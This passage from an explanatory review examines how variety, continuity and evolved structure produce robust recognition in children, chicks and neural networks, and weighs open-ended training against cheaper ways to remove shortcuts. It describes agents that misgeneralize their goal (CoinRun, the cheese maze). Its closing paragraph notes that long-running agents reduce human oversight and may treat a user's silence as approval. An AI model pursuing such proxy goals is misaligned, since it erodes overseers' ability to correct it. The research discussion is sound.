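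Ramirez and colleagues tested whether such an uneven mixture helps a neural network. They trained three networks from scratch on six categories, using either photographs of animals' faces or rendered objects. One training set sampled the individuals in each category evenly. The other had the same number of images but showed a few individuals many times and the rest rarely. The networks then classified individuals that were in neither set. Training on the uneven set gave better results in every comparison, by about 4 points on average.

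The gain is small, and the researchers have not separated the effect of the skewed frequencies from the effect of seeing one object in many ways. Still, most researchers would have expected the even set to give better results because it spreads its images over more individuals. With very little data, varied views of one object may help more than a variety of objects.

### Experiments on variety in human learning

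Raviv, Lupyan and Green (2022), in *How variability shapes learning and generalization*, reviewed research on what varied practice does for people. They conclude that more variable input usually makes learning harder at first but eventually produces more general and robust performance. The Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics, where Raviv worked, reports that the review covered more than 150 studies and found that researchers had used "variability" for at least four different things. Cognition Today, a psychology website, lists them under these names:

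- Numerosity is the number of different examples, such as how many cows a child sees.
- Heterogeneity is how much the examples differ from one another. Three cows of different breeds are more heterogeneous than three of the same breed.
- Contextual diversity is the range of situations in which the examples occur.
- Scheduling is the order and spacing of practice, such as whether a tennis player mixes serves with backhands or practises them in separate blocks.

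An infant sees few different cups (low numerosity) but sees them in fairly varied settings (contextual diversity), so knowing that variety helps people in general doesn't tell us which kind infants depend on. According to the institute, nobody had compared the four kinds of variety directly.

Raviv's explanation of the benefit resembles the argument about the stars and moons. In a caption published by Newswise, Raviv describes a network that learns to identify a fox from rotated, recoloured or partly covered pictures. The network learns more slowly but generalizes better, because the variation shows which features matter. *All the Right Noises* reports a similar benefit from varied backgrounds when young children learn words.

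*Using Theory to Drive Intervention Efficacy* describes a study in which children with developmental language disorder, a lasting difficulty in learning language, practised a point of grammar with either 24 verbs once each or 12 verbs twice each. Both groups had the same amount of practice, but only the children who practised with 24 verbs improved. A later study of the same disorder suggests that variety may work better when it increases gradually than when it starts at its maximum.

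Some exceptions suggest that the kind of variety matters. In *Task-Irrelevant Phase but not Contrast Variability Unlocks Generalization in Visual Perceptual Learning*, people practised a type of fine visual judgement that usually does not transfer even to another part of the screen. Varying the phase of the patterns (roughly where their light and dark bands fall) made the learning generalize, but varying their contrast did not. *The effects of high versus low talker variability and individual aptitude* tested people learning Mandarin tones and found that hearing several speakers gave no better generalization than hearing one. Earlier studies had found a benefit from multiple speakers for consonants, vowels and vocabulary, so the result may be specific to tones.

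Varied practice may also help people by covering more of the test. Gorman and Goldstone (2022), in *An instance-based model account of the benefits of varied practice*, trained people to launch a projectile at a target under either varied or constant conditions. They point out that much of the earlier work ignored how similar each group's practice was to the test. Someone who has practised at several distances is more likely to have practised near the tested distance. Gorman and Goldstone explain the benefit through remembered examples, rather than the general rule that researchers often assume varied practice teaches. Diversity is therefore hard to separate from coverage in human experiments too.

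### One child's recordings

Researchers can test more directly what a child's experience teaches by training a neural network on recordings of it. The best-known recordings are SAYCam, about 500 hours of head-camera video from three children. *Self-supervised learning through the eyes of a child* (2020) reports 221 hours of video for one child, known as S, and about 140 for each of the others. The children wore the cameras for one or two hours a week between the ages of 6 and 32 months.

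Emin Orhan and Brenden Lake trained image networks on this video without labels. In *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases* (2023), they report that the networks learned to separate objects from their surroundings and to group them by kind reasonably well. They argue that children may not need an inborn ability to do either. They caution that the networks may overstate what a child could learn from the same video, because a brain may be unable to learn the way a deep network does. They add that the networks may also understate it, because a network that only watches recordings can't choose what to look at or pick up, as a child can.

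Learning words from such recordings is harder, partly because speech often has little to do with what is in view. Clerkin and Smith (2022) note in *Real-world statistics at two timescales and a mechanism for infant learning* that infants rarely hear any particular object's name. In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a network on 61 hours of S's video and transcripts of the speech. That is roughly 1% of S's waking hours over the period, assuming about 4,000 a year. The network learned much as CLIP does, by matching each utterance with the video frame that accompanied it. Its visual part had trained only on S's recordings.

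In the main test, the network received a word such as "ball" and had to choose the matching frame from four in S's videos. It was correct 61.6% of the time across 22 categories, compared with 25% for guessing. A large CLIP model trained on 400 million image-text pairs scored only slightly higher, at 66.7%. The gap may be small partly because some categories, such as "floor" and "hand", are ambiguous, which limits how well any model can do.

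The test frames came from the same home as the training data, so the test was close to in-distribution. Vong and colleagues also tested the network on 64 categories using images from outside the recordings. It did better than guessing, but its results were modest.

In *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning*, Vong and Lake (2025) repeated the work with automatic transcripts and all three children. On a new test with 41 categories, the best models scored 51% for S, 49% for Y and 43% for A. Vong and Lake suspect that A's recordings were less useful because A's parents often talked to each other about things out of view. Training on all of S's recordings instead of the original subset raised accuracy on the 22 categories only slightly, from 56.9% to 63.2%.

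### Recordings from many children

BabyView is a larger collection with more families. *EgoBabyVLM* (2026) describes an early version with 31 children and more than 800 hours. Frank, Tan and colleagues used 2,441 hours from 48 children in *Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences* (2026). They kept each visual network fixed and trained only the part that connects words to images, so they could compare different visual networks on the same word-learning problem.

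The test used stock photographs of 60 common objects, again with four choices. The model scored 81.6% with a visual network trained on about 1.7 billion web images. With networks trained only on BabyView frames, it scored far lower, though still better than guessing. The web images probably resembled the test photographs more closely than the BabyView frames did, so Frank and colleagues built a second test from BabyView video left out of the word training. The model still scored clearly higher with the web-trained networks.

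The web images differed from BabyView in number and quality as well as variety, so the comparison cannot show how much of the web images' advantage came from variety. At one frame per second, all of BabyView comes to about 10 million frames, less than a hundredth of the web collection.

Frank and colleagues ran one test that changed the variety of the data but not the amount. Word training on recordings from one child or a few children worked about as well as training on the same amount from many. This result is limited because the visual networks had already trained on the full BabyView collection or on the web, so only the word-learning data became less varied. The families were also fairly similar, many of them with high incomes, and were filmed mostly at home.

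The content of the speech mattered much more. Only about 10% of the utterances referred to something visible in the matching frame, based on labels from another AI model. Training on those alone raised accuracy from 81.6% to 88.8%, while removing them from the full set lowered it greatly. Varied speech is of little use for learning nouns if it isn't about what is in view.

The models also learn on a different schedule from children. By their first birthday, children have had more hours of experience than BabyView contains but recognize few of the tested words. They learn very quickly in their second year, whereas the models improve early and gradually. Frank and colleagues can only speculate about why, but the reasons may include better memory, attention and understanding of other people. On a harder vocabulary test designed for children aged 5 to 12, the best model scored only 48%, partly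 because many of the words were not in its training data.

### Chicks raised with one object

Researchers can control everything a newly hatched chick sees, which they can't do with a child. Chicks walk on their first day and imprint on an object they see early in life, becoming attached to it and staying near it. Researchers can then tell if a chick recognizes the object by checking if it prefers that object to others.

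Pandey, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, describe an experiment by Justin Wood with 35 chicks. Each hatched in darkness and spent its first week alone in a chamber with screens on two walls. The only object it saw was a virtual one that turned back and forth through 60 degrees every six seconds. In the second week, one screen showed this object and the other an unfamiliar one, from 12 viewpoint ranges, 11 of them new. A trial counted as correct if the chick spent more time near the familiar object.

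The chicks recognized their object from the familiar viewpoints and from all 11 new ones. They did well even when a new view of their object differed more, pixel by pixel, from the views they had seen than the unfamiliar object did. In *A chicken model for studying the emergence of invariant object recognition*, Wood and Wood (2015) found that three images of an object, taken 15 degrees apart, could be enough for chicks to recognize it from new viewpoints.

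This result is the strongest evidence against the idea that robust recognition requires experience of many objects. Coverage can't explain the result either, because the chicks had never seen the tested views. But it concerns only one kind of robustness, telling two objects apart from new angles in a familiar chamber. The chicks did not have to recognize new members of a category or cope with new scenery.

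The chicks also needed the right kind of experience. According to Pandey and colleagues, chicks fail to form stable representations of objects that move too fast or too jerkily. In *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features*, chicks raised with solid-looking versions of an object learned to recognize them. Chicks raised with line drawings, which lack surface features, did not, even when the drawing turned through a full circle and showed them more viewpoints.

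### Neural networks in the same chambers

Pandey and colleagues then built virtual copies of the chambers and trained networks on images captured by a simulated agent moving around in them. Using 10,000 unlabeled images from each chamber, five learning methods scored between 68.5% and 82.6% at telling the two objects apart from new viewpoints, compared with 50% for guessing.

Unlike the chicks, the networks had some help from labels. To read out each network's answer, the researchers trained a simple classifier on labelled images of both objects from 11 of the 12 viewpoint ranges, then tested it on the remaining one. When they trained the classifier on a single range, accuracy fell but stayed well above chance. In a test without labels, four of the five networks reconstructed the familiar object more accurately than the unfamiliar one.

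Part of the ability came from the architecture. Convolutional networks with random weights scored 60.1% with 10 layers and 76.1% with 34. Training with SimCLR raised the 10-layer network to 88.9% but added only about 4 points to the 34-layer one, so architecture and training could partly replace each other.

Other networks learned by treating frames close together in the video as views of the same thing. A small four-layer network improved from 52.5%, near chance, to 77.2%. Transformers, which have fewer built-in assumptions about how images are laid out, also learned the task this way. *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* (2023) concludes from similar work that transformers do not need more data than newborn animals. A chick that takes in ten images a second would collect about 3 million in its first week, even if it slept half the time. One object can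 therefore supply a large dataset, though not a varied one in the usual sense.

Pandey and colleagues also trained the networks on the same number of frames from head cameras that adults wore in everyday life. They describe the results as similar to those from the chambers, but seven of the 11 networks did significantly better with the everyday video, two did worse and two showed no clear difference. The everyday video didn't show the chamber or the test objects, which makes those results more impressive. Variety was not necessary for this task, but it seems to have helped most networks.

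### Children and distorted pictures

*The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness* (Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann, 2022) compared 146 children aged 4 to 15 with adults and neural networks. Participants saw each picture for 0.3 seconds and pointed to one of 16 categories. The researchers made some pictures harder to recognize by turning up to 35% of the pixels black or white, or by warping the image.

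The youngest children, aged 4 to 6, made more mistakes than adults even on clear pictures, mostly because they did poorly on certain categories, such as clocks. But distortion reduced their accuracy by nearly the same proportion as adults'. They also did better on distorted pictures than networks trained on ImageNet, though networks trained on much larger datasets did as well as people or better.

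Huber and colleagues estimated how many images a child has seen, to compare children's experience with the networks'. A five-year-old has been awake for about 99 million seconds and has made about 254 million glances, each at a new point. Successive glances often produce nearly identical images, so the researchers consider 11 to 85 million images a more reasonable range. The most robust network had trained on 3.6 billion images, each seen twice. Its accuracy on distorted pictures was close to that of 13- to 15-year-olds, who had made at most about 780 million glances.

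Whether a child and a network have seen similar numbers of images depends on how one counts. A network trained on 14 million images was about as robust as a child of six or seven, and the low estimate of how many images a child has seen by that age is similar. But the network went through its images 30 times, for a total of 420 million. A child's images also differ from a network's because they come as continuous scenes with sound and touch.

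Children and networks also seem to reach their answers differently. When a picture combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin, the youngest children's recognizable answers followed the shape 88% of the time and adults' 97%. For the networks, the figure ranged from 8% to 57%. Children also tended to make mistakes on the same pictures as adults, while the networks made mistakes on different ones.

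### Variety, continuity and evolved structure

Huber and colleagues' results count against quantity of visual experience as the explanation for human robustness. Between the ages of 5 and 14, the total number of glances a child has made roughly triples, yet resistance to distortion hardly changes. The results are much weaker evidence about variety, because the researchers counted images without measuring how different they were, and a five-year-old has already seen familiar things in dim light, in rain and through dirty windows.

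The chick experiments make it unlikely that seeing varied objects explains the ability to recognize things from new angles. Seeing varied views may explain it, but the effect of variety is hard to separate from that of continuity, since a moving animal gets both at once. Continuity lets a learner infer that two very different images show the same thing. The chicks' need for slow, smooth motion is good evidence that they use this information, and the moving agent's advantage in Hill and colleagues' simulated room is consistent with learning from continuity. *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes* (2025) argues that an infant's blurred, weakly coloured and continuous early vision also steers learning towards shape.

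The networks trained on BabyView learned from individual frames and could not use their order, so their poor results are little evidence against continuity, even though a child's video is continuous. Huber and colleagues report an earlier estimate by Orhan that networks would need millions of years of natural visual experience to match people at recognizing objects. That estimate extrapolates far beyond the data, but it suggests that the learning methods of the time lacked something children have.

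Evolved structure could be part of what they were missing. It would explain why chicks can recognize objects so soon after hatching and why robustness appears so early in children. The untrained networks show that structure alone can provide some of the ability. But some of what is present at birth may not be inherited. Before an animal's eyes open, waves of spontaneous activity cross its retina. *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds* (2026) trained transformers on simulated waves and found that they developed three characteristic features of a newborn visual system.

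The three explanations probably all contribute, in proportions that depend on the task. For recognizing an object from a new angle, the evidence better supports continuity and evolved structure. In the experiments Raviv and colleagues review, variety plays a larger role in applying a word or a skill to new cases. Variety is also hard to rule out even for a chick that has seen only one object, because the chick inherits a visual system that evolved over many generations in changing light, weather and surroundings. Those conditions may have contributed to its robustness.

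## The case for and against open-ended experience as an engineering method

Animals evolved, and children grow up, in situations that nobody chose as training data. Some AI researchers want to train models in a similar way, on an open-ended supply of experience that keeps producing new situations. As a method for making models robust, this proposal rests on three premises:

1. Shortcuts fail when conditions vary.
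2. An unending supply of new situations breaks every shortcut that matters.
3. A learner whose shortcuts keep failing ends up relying on the relevant factors.

The first premise is true only if the variation separates the shortcut from the relevant factor. The 100,000 CoinRun levels varied widely, but the coin was always at the far end. An advocate of open-ended training could answer that an unending supply of levels would eventually include some with the coin elsewhere.

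### What the advocates propose

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, call a system open-ended if an observer finds its products both novel and learnable. The products might be training tasks or an agent's successive skills. The observer tries to predict later products from earlier ones, and ℓ(t, T) is the error in predicting product T after seeing the first t. The system is novel if, for every t and every later T, there is a still later T′ with

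E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].

In other words, something harder to predict always lies further ahead. The system is learnable if seeing more products makes the later ones easier to predict, so that whenever t < t′ < T,

E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

A television showing random static doesn't meet this definition, because the observer soon learns the pattern of the noise and then sees nothing new. A television that keeps jumping to unrelated channels doesn't meet it either, because earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one.

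Hughes and colleagues argue that a superhuman intelligence would have to be open-ended, since by definition it could do things no person can. They doubt that anyone could efficiently collect a fixed dataset that teaches this ability, because making discoveries means responding to what one has already found. DeepMind's AdA agent met their definition of open-endedness only for a while, as its new skills began to level off after about a month of training. They attribute this to the limits of its tasks and its network.

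Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, want agents to learn mainly from the consequences of their own actions. Such an agent would keep learning for years instead of starting afresh with each conversation. Its rewards would come from measured results, such as a student's exam marks, rather than a person's opinion of its advice. One of their examples is AlphaProof, which proves mathematical theorems. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated 100 million more through reinforcement learning.

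Both papers are mainly about gaining knowledge and abilities that human data do not contain, rather than removing shortcuts. Silver and Sutton come closest to the argument about robustness when they say an agent that keeps learning could adapt to broken hardware or a pandemic, while a fixed system might not. Hughes and colleagues list goal misgeneralization among the risks of open-ended systems, so they do not assume that open-endedness prevents it.

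A system can also meet Hughes and colleagues' definition of open-endedness without exposing shortcuts. A generator could produce ever stranger barns, fences and breeds of cow but always put the cow on grass. An observer might still find the pictures novel and learnable indefinitely, because under the definition the observer decides which features are worth predicting. An engineer who wants variety that exposes shortcuts therefore has to design the system to produce it.

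### Rare situations in an endless supply

Even if training includes situations that expose a shortcut, they may be too rare to change what the model learns. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* proves this and illustrates it with a simulated mouse in the cheese maze. Always going to the usual corner lowers the mouse's reward only in the few mazes where the cheese is somewhere else.

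Suppose the cheese is outside the corner in a share α of the training mazes, total rewards range from 0 to 1, and training counts as complete when the average reward is within ε of the best possible. If α is no larger than ε, a mouse that always heads for the corner can still meet that standard. For example, if the cheese is elsewhere in one maze in 1,000, failing in those mazes lowers the average reward by at most 0.001. A set of a billion mazes would include about a million of these exceptions, but failing in them would lower the average reward by no more than it would in a set of a thousand.

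The theorem shows only that the habit can survive training. In CoinRun, moving the coin in 2% of levels was enough to weaken the habit of going right.

Choosing the levels deliberately gives a stronger guarantee. In the paper's alternative, an adversary picks the training levels where the agent's expected regret is highest. If the agent gets within ε of the lowest possible worst-case regret, its average reward is within ε of the best possible for any mixture of the available levels, however rare some of them were originally. In experiments with simulated mazes, agents trained on randomly drawn levels learned the wrong goal when levels that distinguish it from the right one were rare. Agents trained with regret-based methods were more likely to learn the right goal, but sometimes failed.

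The guarantee assumes that the generator can produce the revealing levels and that the reward is correct in them. The researchers acknowledge that real reward functions may be wrong in these unusual cases. The second premise is therefore much more plausible when someone selects levels for the agent's failures than when the supply of levels is merely endless.

### What replaces a broken shortcut

A learner whose shortcut has failed may memorize the exceptions or find another shortcut, perhaps one that combines several cues, instead of learning the relevant factor. Richens and Everitt give the third premise only limited support, because their theorem about causal models assumes an agent that is already robust. They do argue that training across many domains gives an agent an incentive to learn a causal model.

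In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) studied small networks that each draw a single picture by computing each pixel's colour from its position. Some came from Picbreeder, a project in which people bred pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they found interesting, with no fixed target. One of these networks draws a skull. The researchers used ordinary training to make another network draw the same skull, then compared how the two produced it.

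The bred network built the picture from parts that each did one recognizable job. In the trained network, the information for a single feature was scattered across disconnected parts that also affected unrelated features. Kumar and colleagues suggest that in such a network, changing the colour of a person's hair might also change the leaves in the background. When they varied the weights, the bred networks were far better at changing one meaningful aspect of a picture at a time.

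If large models have the same problem, two of them could score equally well on a test and still differ in how well they handle cases with little training data. The experiment is weak evidence for this. Kumar and colleagues did not test the networks on unfamiliar data, and the bred networks had grown their own structure, so the method of search was not the only difference. "Open-ended" here also means searching without a fixed goal, not training on varied data. They present their idea as a hypothesis and do not claim that Picbreeder's method is better than ordinary training.

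### The cost of covering combinations

Variety also takes money and time. Suppose a scene has ten attributes, such as the animal, the ground, the weather and the camera angle, and each can take ten values. That makes ten billion combinations. Huber and colleagues estimate that a young child makes about 50 million glances a year. At that rate, glancing once at each combination would take about 200 years, or 2,000 years if the scene had an eleventh attribute.

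A single example of each would not be enough either. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, counted how often 4,029 concepts appeared in five image-text datasets. They compared the counts with the performance of 34 models, ten of them versions of CLIP and the rest image generators. For CLIP, accuracy on a concept with n training examples roughly followed

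accuracy = a + b · log₁₀(n).

Each gain of s points therefore multiplies the number of examples needed by 10^(s/b). The value of b differs between models and datasets. If b were 10 points, going from 40% to 70% would take a thousand times as many examples.

The trend remained when Udandarao and colleagues tested a model trained without the 50 million images most similar to the tests, and when they tested models trained only on synthetic images and captions. However, the trend comes from comparing different concepts, not the same concept before and after adding examples, and rare concepts may be harder to recognize for reasons other than their rarity.

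More than two thirds of the concepts were extremely rare in the datasets. The researchers built a test from 290 of the rarest, including eggnog and the wormsnake, and CLIP models scored up to 20 points lower on it than on ImageNet. The gap seemed to narrow for larger models. The same concepts tended to be rare in every dataset, even though people had collected and filtered the datasets in different ways. These concepts would probably stay rare even in an endless supply of web images.

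The usual reply to the objection about cost is that a model does not need to see every combination of attributes. To keep a model from relying on grass to identify cows, the training set only has to include each animal on each kind of ground, not each of those pairings in every kind of weather and from every camera angle. The table gives the number of different scenes needed for increasingly thorough coverage of the ten attributes.

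| What the training set has to include | Scenes needed |
|---|---|
| Every value of each attribute | 10 |
| Every pair of values from any two attributes | 121 or fewer |
| Every triple of values from any three attributes | 1,331 or fewer |
| Every full combination | 10 billion |

Covering every pair takes so few scenes because each scene shows 45 pairs. Even if the values were chosen at random, about 1,300 scenes would have a 99% chance of including every pair. Shortcuts that combine several cues require larger sets of scenes, and the model may need many images of each scene.

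Structured representations could further reduce the need for varied experience. Suppose scenes have ten attributes with ten possible values each, which gives ten billion combinations. If a model's features were perfectly additive, its features for one starting scene and the 90 scenes that differ from it in a single attribute would determine its features for all the others. But networks trained from scratch on colours and shapes developed strongly additive features only after seeing most of the combinations.

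These savings depend on an engineer who knows the ten attributes and can vary them independently. The attributes do not vary independently in natural experience, where cows, for example, usually appear on grass. Natural experience can also be slow to collect. Silver and Sutton point out that a new drug still needs real-world trials, even if an AI system designs it quickly.

### Can an algorithm determine what is relevant?

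Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, raise an objection that more data could not resolve. They argue that algorithms work in a "small world", in which someone has already defined the possible inputs, actions and goals. An organism lives in a "large world", where indefinitely many features might matter. Before the organism can solve a problem, it has to work out what the problem is and which features belong to it.

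An algorithm for choosing those features would need its own definition of where to search, and choosing that definition raises the same problem. Jaeger and colleagues also deny that relevant things share any property that a programmer could specify in advance, because what matters depends on who is acting and in what situation. For example, water is syrupy to a single-celled paramecium, which has to drill its way through, but thin to a porpoise, which benefits from a streamlined body.

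Jaeger and colleagues argue that organisms can determine relevance because they have goals of their own. A living cell must keep rebuilding itself or die, so some things are good or bad for it even if nobody has given it a task. A machine's goals, in their account, come from outside. They conclude that computation can never fully capture how organisms determine relevance, though they accept that algorithms can imitate parts of the process. If they are right, even an endless simulator is a small world, because its rules limit what can happen in it.

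In *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, Simon (2024) answers a similar argument by Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith. They claim that some systems are too complex for any computer to model adequately, yet people cope with them, so human intelligence cannot be computation. Simon replies that "cope" is ambiguous. If it means doing as well as someone with accurate models would, people do not cope. For example, nobody can reliably predict the weather a month ahead. If it only means getting by, imperfect models may be enough.

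The same reply might work against Jaeger and colleagues. Evolution or training could give a system a rough sense of what usually matters, though the system would sometimes miss something, as people do. Jaeger and colleagues discuss such rules of thumb and object that an agent must already know which features matter before it can choose the right rule. But a system could also learn from experience which rule to use, without a perfect method for choosing.

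*Classical computationalism and the many problems of cognitive relevance* argues that some versions of the relevance problem arise only if we greatly overestimate what people can do. It says that others are hard research problems, but that any theory of thinking has to solve them, whether or not it treats thinking as computation.

Another reply is that machines can have goals of their own. *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning Problems for Goal-Conditioned Agents* (2023) describes research on agents that generate or select their own goals. Jaeger and colleagues would probably answer that a designer still chose the process that produces those goals, and that the agent has nothing at stake.

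This disagreement matters less than it seems for most engineering. A cow recognizer does not need to care about cows, because the engineer can specify the task and test directly whether the recognizer uses the relevant features, by changing the animal and the background separately. Researchers can write such tests for language models too. *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (2025) uses written questions to test them on the frame problem, an old puzzle about how a machine can handle all the facts that its actions leave unchanged. The objection is stronger for an agent that must act in situations where nobody could have specified the task.

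In *Realize What Matters*, Theologitis, Light and colleagues (2026) even built a system on the theory of relevance that Jaeger and colleagues use. John Vervaeke, one of the philosophers behind the objection, had helped develop that theory. The system, R3Con, answers questions about document collections too large for a language model to read at once. It first summarizes what each document contributes to the question, then repeats this using the summaries of the other documents. Finally, it organizes the information in a form that suits the question, such as a table.

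In one example, the system has to identify everyone Dracula killed in Bram Stoker's novel. A newspaper report mentions an unidentified corpse tied to a ship's wheel, which at first has no clear connection to the question. Its relevance becomes clear when the system reads the captain's log, in which he plans to tie his hands to the wheel. On two benchmarks, R3Con scored about 20 and 8 percentage points higher than the best other method tested. These results do not refute Jaeger and colleagues, because a person still supplies the question, but they show that a partial imitation can be useful.

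### Cheaper ways to remove a shortcut

Engineers also have to weigh open-ended experience against simpler methods. Recent experiments compare only some of these methods, and on different tasks. The 2025 maze study compares selected training levels with random ones, while Theologitis and colleagues compare added structure with larger models. The most efficient method depends largely on what the engineer already knows.

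Targeted counterexamples usually take the least effort when the engineer knows the shortcut and can easily produce cases that break it. For example, someone who suspects that an image recognizer identifies cows by the grass around them can photograph cows on beaches. If the shortcut is unknown but a simulator can produce situations that expose it, selecting levels by regret can find those situations automatically. This takes extra computation because the program has to estimate how much better the agent could have done on each level.

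Built-in structure is more efficient than varied experience when the engineer knows in advance which factors are irrelevant or how they combine, especially if data are expensive. Chicks that have seen only one object can recognize it from new angles, perhaps because evolution supplied much of the structure they need. The additive classifier that Mahajan and colleagues built did better on combinations missing from its training data without extra pictures.

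Structure can also make up for a smaller model. R3Con outperformed every competing method that used a 35-billion-parameter model, while using a model with 4 billion parameters on one benchmark and 9 billion on the other. With the 35-billion-parameter model, it outperformed Anthropic's Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 5 at less than a third of the cost. These benchmarks tested reasoning over documents, not resistance to shortcuts. Structure can do harm if its assumptions are wrong, as when a network that ignores position is given a task in which position matters.

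Data augmentation creates new training examples by altering existing ones, for instance by recolouring a picture or replacing its background. It takes the least effort of any method when a program can make the change without changing the right answer. A photograph of a cow still shows a cow when turned upside down, but a 6 becomes a 9. Augmentation is also limited to changes that the program can make well, which probably explains why generated images helped so little with DomainNet's quick drawings.

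Learning during use makes most sense when nobody can predict the new conditions, mistakes do little harm, and feedback is quick and reliable. An AI language tutor could adjust its lessons after each test, but a driverless car can't safely discover by trial and error that it has been relying on the wrong cue. Where mistakes could do serious harm, the agent could instead recognize that a situation is unfamiliar and ask an expert, an approach from earlier work cited in the maze study. This would take less work than preparing for every possibility if such situations are rare and the agent can recognize them.

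Silver and Sutton acknowledge that agents acting on their own for long periods give people fewer opportunities to intervene. They suggest an agent could revise its reward function when people show concern, though they say this would not guarantee its goals match what people want. The agent also has to interpret signs of concern correctly. If it learns to rely on something that usually accompanies approval, such as a user's silence, more experience could strengthen that shortcut instead of removing it.
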